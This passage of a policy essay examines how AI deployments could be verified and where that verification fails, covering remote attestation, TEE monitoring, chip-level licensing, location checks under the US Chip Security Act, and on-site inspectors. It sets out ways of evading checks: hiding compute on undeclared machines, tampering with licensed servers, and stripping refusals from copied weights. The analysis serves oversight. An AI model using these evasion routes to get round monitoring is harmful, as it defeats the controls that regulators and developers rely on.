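| The verifier keeps supplying something the operator needs | Yes, customers bring revenue | Partly, through keys, updates and later models | No | Only if the state depends on foreign chips or software |
| The operator gains by passing | Yes, passing helps to sell the service | Usually, to keep the licence | Rarely, except for hosting companies | Only if it wants a rival to believe it |
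| Someone who wants the check to work guards or inspects the hardware | Partly, since the guards work for the company | No, unless an outside company runs the machines | No | No, without foreign inspectors |
| Operators are few and identifiable | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but hard to punish |
| Each device has its own revocable key | Yes, on suitable servers | Yes, if the developer approves individual servers | No, other machines can run the model | Only if the chip maker resists the state's pressure |
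| The measured item is the property that matters | Partly | Partly, since a hash covers weights and filters but not behaviour | No, an altered copy never reports | Partly, since undeclared machines don't report |
| A limited delay is enough | Often, since the developer can withdraw a bad version | Sometimes, but not if someone copies the weights | No, nobody can recall copies | Rarely |

### Four predictions

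A hosted model comes closest to meeting all seven conditions. A developer that forged its reports would risk its whole business, while a user who tries to get past a filter risks little more than losing an account. Most misuse will therefore probably come from users the filters fail to stop, and attestation can't do much to prevent that.

Most licensed customers have too much to lose to attack their own servers. An employee or an intruder might, and one success could affect every site, because copied weights can run without check-ins. Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking readable weights, and the sites are independent. With N sites, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

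1 − 0.999^N

If each site independently had a 0.1% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach would be about 2% for 20 sites, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is invented, but the risk rises with the number of sites, which gives developers a reason to license their most dangerous models to very few customers.

None of the conditions applies to the people most likely to misuse an open-weight model. A state is easy to identify, but no court can make it pay a fine to a rival, and it can open its chips in its own laboratories.

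These are predictions for the period to the end of 2028.

| Setting | Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Users who get past filters will cause far more known misuse than forged attestation | A large provider turns out to have served an altered model for months with valid-looking reports, and this did more harm than its users' misuse |
| Licensed deployments | Nearly all customers will pass honestly, and the first serious public failure will involve an insider, an intruder or stolen weights at one site | Random inspections find tampering at more than 1% of sites, or the first serious failure is a flaw that affects many sites at once |
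| Open-weight models | People will publish altered versions of every leading model within weeks, whatever check-ins its developer requests | A leading model goes six months without a public altered version that refuses much less and keeps 90% of its ability |
| States | No rival government will accept remote attestation without inspectors | Two rival governments agree to rely on attestation alone |

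The prediction about open-weight models is the safest, since people already routinely do what it predicts. The prediction about licensed deployments is the hardest to test, because a customer who forges its reports looks honest when checked remotely. To test it, inspectors would have to visit a random sample of sites. If 1% of sites had visibly altered machines, the chance of finding none in 300 visits would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

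### Moving the check into the chip

Several proposals would put the check in or around the AI chip, where the operator's ordinary software has less control over it. If they worked, some entries in the conditions table would change.

| Proposal | What it would check | What it would leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Whether the chip has permission to do more computing | What the chip computes |
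| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) | Whether the chip's work follows agreed rules | Chips without the extra hardware |
| Refusing uncertified models | Whether an approved body has signed the weights | What people do with an approved model |
| TEE-based monitoring | Whether approved software, including its filters and logs, is running | Work done outside the TEE |
| Location checks | Whether the chip is close enough to a known server | Everything the chip does there |

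Under offline licensing, each licence would allow a chip a set amount of computing, after which the chip would stop or slow down until its owner supplied a new licence. The owner could deliver the licence as a short file, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection. This resembles the 14-day tokens in the 2K games, except that the chip would enforce the limit. A regulator could cut off an owner who broke the rules, but only after learning of the violation from another source, because a licensed chip would run a model without safeguards as well as one with them.

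FlexHEG would add a separate processor that monitors the AI chip and enforces rules, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The rules could cover the signed receipts for computing work described earlier, and the owner and a regulator could agree on new rules later. The enclosure is the most important part for a licensed deployment, because it is meant to stop physical attacks like those of autumn 2025.

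A chip could also load only weights signed by a certifier, much as the Xbox One runs only approved software. Retraining a model would change its weights and invalidate the signature. This is the most direct way to block altered open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one still needs a chip to run it. But existing chips would still run them, and every company that retrained a model for its own work would need a new signature. A general-purpose chip would also have to distinguish a model from any other large set of numbers.

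Gloria Z considers a stricter version, a chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits. The chip could run no other model, but companies release new models so often that it would soon be obsolete. Gloria Z also points out that researchers studying hardware proposals, including offline licensing and FlexHEG, tend to warn of long lead times. TEEs have the advantage of already being on sale.

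### The case for TEEs

Gloria Z wrote *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international agreement to restrict the development of superintelligence. The paper mainly argues that governments can have AI that is both private and monitored. The software inside a TEE could pass every request through a safety filter and send suspicious ones to a second private system for a decision. It could also write a summary of each job to a log that nobody can edit without being detected. An auditor would check that this software was running, without reading anyone's conversations.

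Companies that sell private AI services already have a commercial reason to build much of the attestation system. Gloria Z hopes regulators can add safety rules to these products instead of persuading companies to build a separate system. This seems realistic for hosted models. In a licensed deployment, though, a customer may want proof that the developer can't see its data but have no interest in proving anything about its own conduct.

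An auditor would have to establish that an operator's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nothing is missing. TEEs help with accuracy and rules, but much less with completeness, because an operator can start a second virtual machine beside the approved one. Gloria Z gives an example with 10,000 graphics chips, each doing 10^15 calculations a second. If 1% of that capacity escapes the auditor, the hidden work adds up to

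100 × 10^15 × 10^7 seconds = 10^24 calculations

in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. That is the strict limit on training in MIRI's proposed treaty. An operator could therefore break the treaty in four months while accounting for 99% of its chips.

Auditors could look for hidden work by measuring the building's electricity use and network traffic, or by repeating randomly chosen jobs to see whether the declared results match. They could also give a chip a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared weights are already in its memory. Each of these signals is imperfect, but an operator hiding work would have to keep all of them consistent with its false declarations.

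Gloria Z's biggest worry is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. They can inspect published source code and rebuild a program from it, but chip designs, factories and supply chains are mostly closed. Sending an auditor into the factory would help only people who trust the auditor. Outsiders also can't see who has access to the manufacturers' certifying keys.

Open chip designs would make this somewhat easier. Gloria Z mentions OpenTitan, an open security chip design, and says some projects of this kind have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. The factory would still be hard to inspect, and no settled method exists for proving where a chip's keys came from.

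How much this matters depends on who needs convincing. An American developer that licenses a model to a bank probably trusts an American chip maker, or at least trusts it more than it trusts every future bank employee, so its main problem is the bank's physical access to the server. A government that suspects a rival has a deeper problem, because the rival may be able to pressure the company that made the chips and their keys.

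### The US Chip Security Act

Location checks have advanced furthest politically. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US House and Senate in May 2025, would help stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants confidence that exported chips don't end up with the Chinese military (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

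Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its own key. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

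If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because busy networks cause delays too. Like safety attestation, this location check also depends on the chip's key staying secret.

Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The servers would then cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, a small sum for an industry that sells single shipments worth far more.

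Sources conflict on how the House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The congressional record of actions, as reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, gives a recorded vote of 42 to 0, and so does the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor. The record of actions is the better authority. In June it still showed no vote by the full House.

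Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In late June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the House's bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Offering an amendment doesn't add it to a bill, and the later signs of progress come mainly from the Senate. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the Act. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, had signed off the day before. The Act was close to passing but was not yet law, and Congress had not released the final text.

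Huizenga's June version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Instead of a location check, the department could accept regular on-site audits, or statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips. The rules would cover only AI data-centre chips located outside the United States.

Much of the argument has been about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The June text says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which ties a chip's operation to a place. This clause prevents officials from reading the Act as an order to require a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a chip maker from building one or change the government's other legal powers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security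 Act*, which supports the bill, overstates the clause by describing it as explicitly forbidding kill switches.

Opponents worry about what the Chip Security Act might lead to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points to a clause in the Senate bill that tells officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. It argues that this amounts to a kill switch, and that attackers could use any new mechanism to find or disable chips in hospitals and government systems. The clause requires only a study, and Huizenga's June version drops that wording, though it allows officials to study other ways of preventing unauthorised use. The concern about new flaws is stronger, since every mechanism on a chip adds code that somebody can attack.

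Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has argued that kill switches and backdoors would be dangerous and would make it lose the trust of foreign customers. Transformer notes that location checks require neither. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

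Nvidia's position may be changing. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to Faisal, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. That week Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. This makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, but foreign customers could still turn to Chinese chips if they came to see American ones as surveillance devices.

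Even a perfect location check would not show whether a model's safeguards were intact. A chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia would pass while running a model with its refusals removed. The Act's indirect effects may matter more for AI safety. The June version would allow the Commerce Department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would help anyone looking for an undeclared second copy of a model. It would also require officials to estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale, for which there is no good public estimate today.

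### Twenty mechanisms and a determined state

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) classifies twenty ways to govern AI models while people are using them. Six monitor use, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven enforce limits. Fifteen of the twenty build on commercial technology already in production. These include counting each customer's usage, filtering answers and shutting down a deployment.

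That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rating measures only whether a major provider already runs the underlying technology. Ansari separately examines how each mechanism would hold up against four types of adversary: the model's developer, the company that deploys it, a user, and someone who retrains it. Each type can have low, medium or high capability, which gives twelve combinations per mechanism and 240 in all.

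Ansari treats 86 of the 240 cases as not applicable. The ratings for the other 154 add up to 38 adequate, 68 partial and 48 inadequate, so the mechanisms are adequate in about a quarter of the cases where they apply. None is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Retraining removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on an outside platform can survive it.

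TEE attestation is not among the fifteen. According to documents Ansari collected in May 2026, Google and Amazon sold TEEs as infrastructure, but none of the four providers examined offered attested answers through its ordinary AI service. Ansari expects such answers to be feasible within two or three years and attributes their absence to product decisions rather than missing technology. Attestation itself is rated adequate for two of the twelve adversary combinations and partial for six.

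These ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness and agreed exactly on five, which is decent agreement on a small sample. The evidence also comes from large cloud providers, so little of it applies to licensed deployments, where the operator has more control and attestation would probably do worse.

The finding about states fits the older record well. The attackers of payment terminals, phones and game servers were criminals or hobbyists, and defenders could cut off anyone they caught. Those defenders never had to convince a suspicious government that another government, with its own chip laboratories, was telling the truth.

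### What a delay is worth for AI

Copy protection can succeed by lasting twelve weeks, since Volckmann found that later breaks cost publishers almost nothing. A stripped AI model is as useful on its two-hundredth day as on its first. The extra danger ends only when an equally capable open-weight model arrives, because people can strip that one too. If a licensed model is L months ahead of the open ones at release, and its protection fails after t months, then

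extra exposure = L − t months

or zero if the protection outlasts the lead. Casper and colleagues put the lead at 6 to 12 months. With a lead of nine months, a break in the first month leaves eight months of extra exposure, and a break in the sixth leaves three.

Each additional month of protection is therefore worth about the same until the lead runs out. For a game, by contrast, the first six weeks of protection are worth roughly three times as much as the next six. An AI developer needs longer protection than a game publisher, but it can shorten the period by offering the model only as a hosted service at first. If it did so for six months before licensing the model to customers, the protection on their machines would need to last three months instead of nine.

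Delaying the failure of a model's safeguards reduces the damage only if defenders use the time; otherwise the damage just happens later. Suppose a new model is good at finding software flaws, and defenders use it to fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. If its safeguards fail after one month, 90% of the flaws will still be open to attackers. If they fail after nine months, about 39% (0.9^9) will be. Some defences take longer than nine months, such as developing a vaccine or replacing old equipment in a power station.

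A licensed model's average lead over open-weight models may be a poor guide to a particular danger. Open-weight models could match it on general tests while remaining well behind in biology, or they could catch up in hacking first. A developer would need to estimate the lead separately for each ability it is worried about. If a single misuse could kill many people, even a short period of exposure may be too long.

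### Whether past break times still apply

Many Denuvo games went uncracked for years largely because so few people were trying to crack them. Suppose one person takes a month to remove the protection from one game. Two people would need five years to crack 120 games, while twenty would need six months. With twenty people, the average game would be cracked much sooner, even though the protection was no weaker.

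AI can supply some of that missing labour. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run. Defeating a check on one's own machine is a different task, but it also depends on finding flaws in complicated software. Software checks will therefore probably be broken faster than they were in the past, and the fact that a check went unbroken before 2026 is weak evidence that it will last.

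Physical attacks should change more slowly because someone still has to get hold of the server and work on it by hand, although AI can help with planning and analysis. So the hardware record is a somewhat better guide than the games record, at least for flaws that nobody can reach through software.

Defenders can use AI too. Gloria Z expects AI both to make attacks on TEEs harder to withstand and to speed up fixes. The advantage probably goes to whoever can change their side faster. A verifier can update its server within hours, but a flaw in a chip remains until the owner replaces the chip. An AI developer should therefore rely as little as possible on parts of a check that it can't replace, and plan to revise the rest often.

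### Assessors on site

Leading developers have recently begun to give outside evaluators internal access to their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

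Human assessors can learn things that a hash can't show, such as whether staff act on a filter's warnings, which cases the filter missed, and whether there is a second server that nobody mentioned. They may also recognise a problem that no one thought to measure. But assessors can examine only what they have time for, and their access under these agreements depends on the company's consent. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal powers, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't end the arrangement.

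The assessors work at the developers, where they can examine hosted models and the companies' own conduct. They don't inspect the customers that run licensed models. If a developer had 10,000 licensed sites and each inspector could visit 100 a year, visiting every site annually would take 100 inspectors. Three inspectors could visit 300 sites chosen at random, which would be enough to find out whether tampering was common. But any one dishonest customer would have only a 3% chance of a visit that year.

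Inspections and check-ins are more useful together. Check-ins cover every site every few days but are vulnerable to a customer who opens the server. Although inspectors visit rarely, they can see whether the server's seals are intact and count the machines in the room. A developer could first inspect sites with unexplained failures, hardware repairs or a sudden change in how they use the model, then choose others at random so that no customer could be sure of avoiding a visit. The licence would have to give inspectors a right of entry and include rules to protect the customer's data.

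Between rival states, inspections would provide the main evidence, and attestation would save the inspectors some work. Inspectors could choose chips at random and take them away for examination, which addresses the worry about auditing hardware better than any signed report. But a government would first have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most secret buildings.
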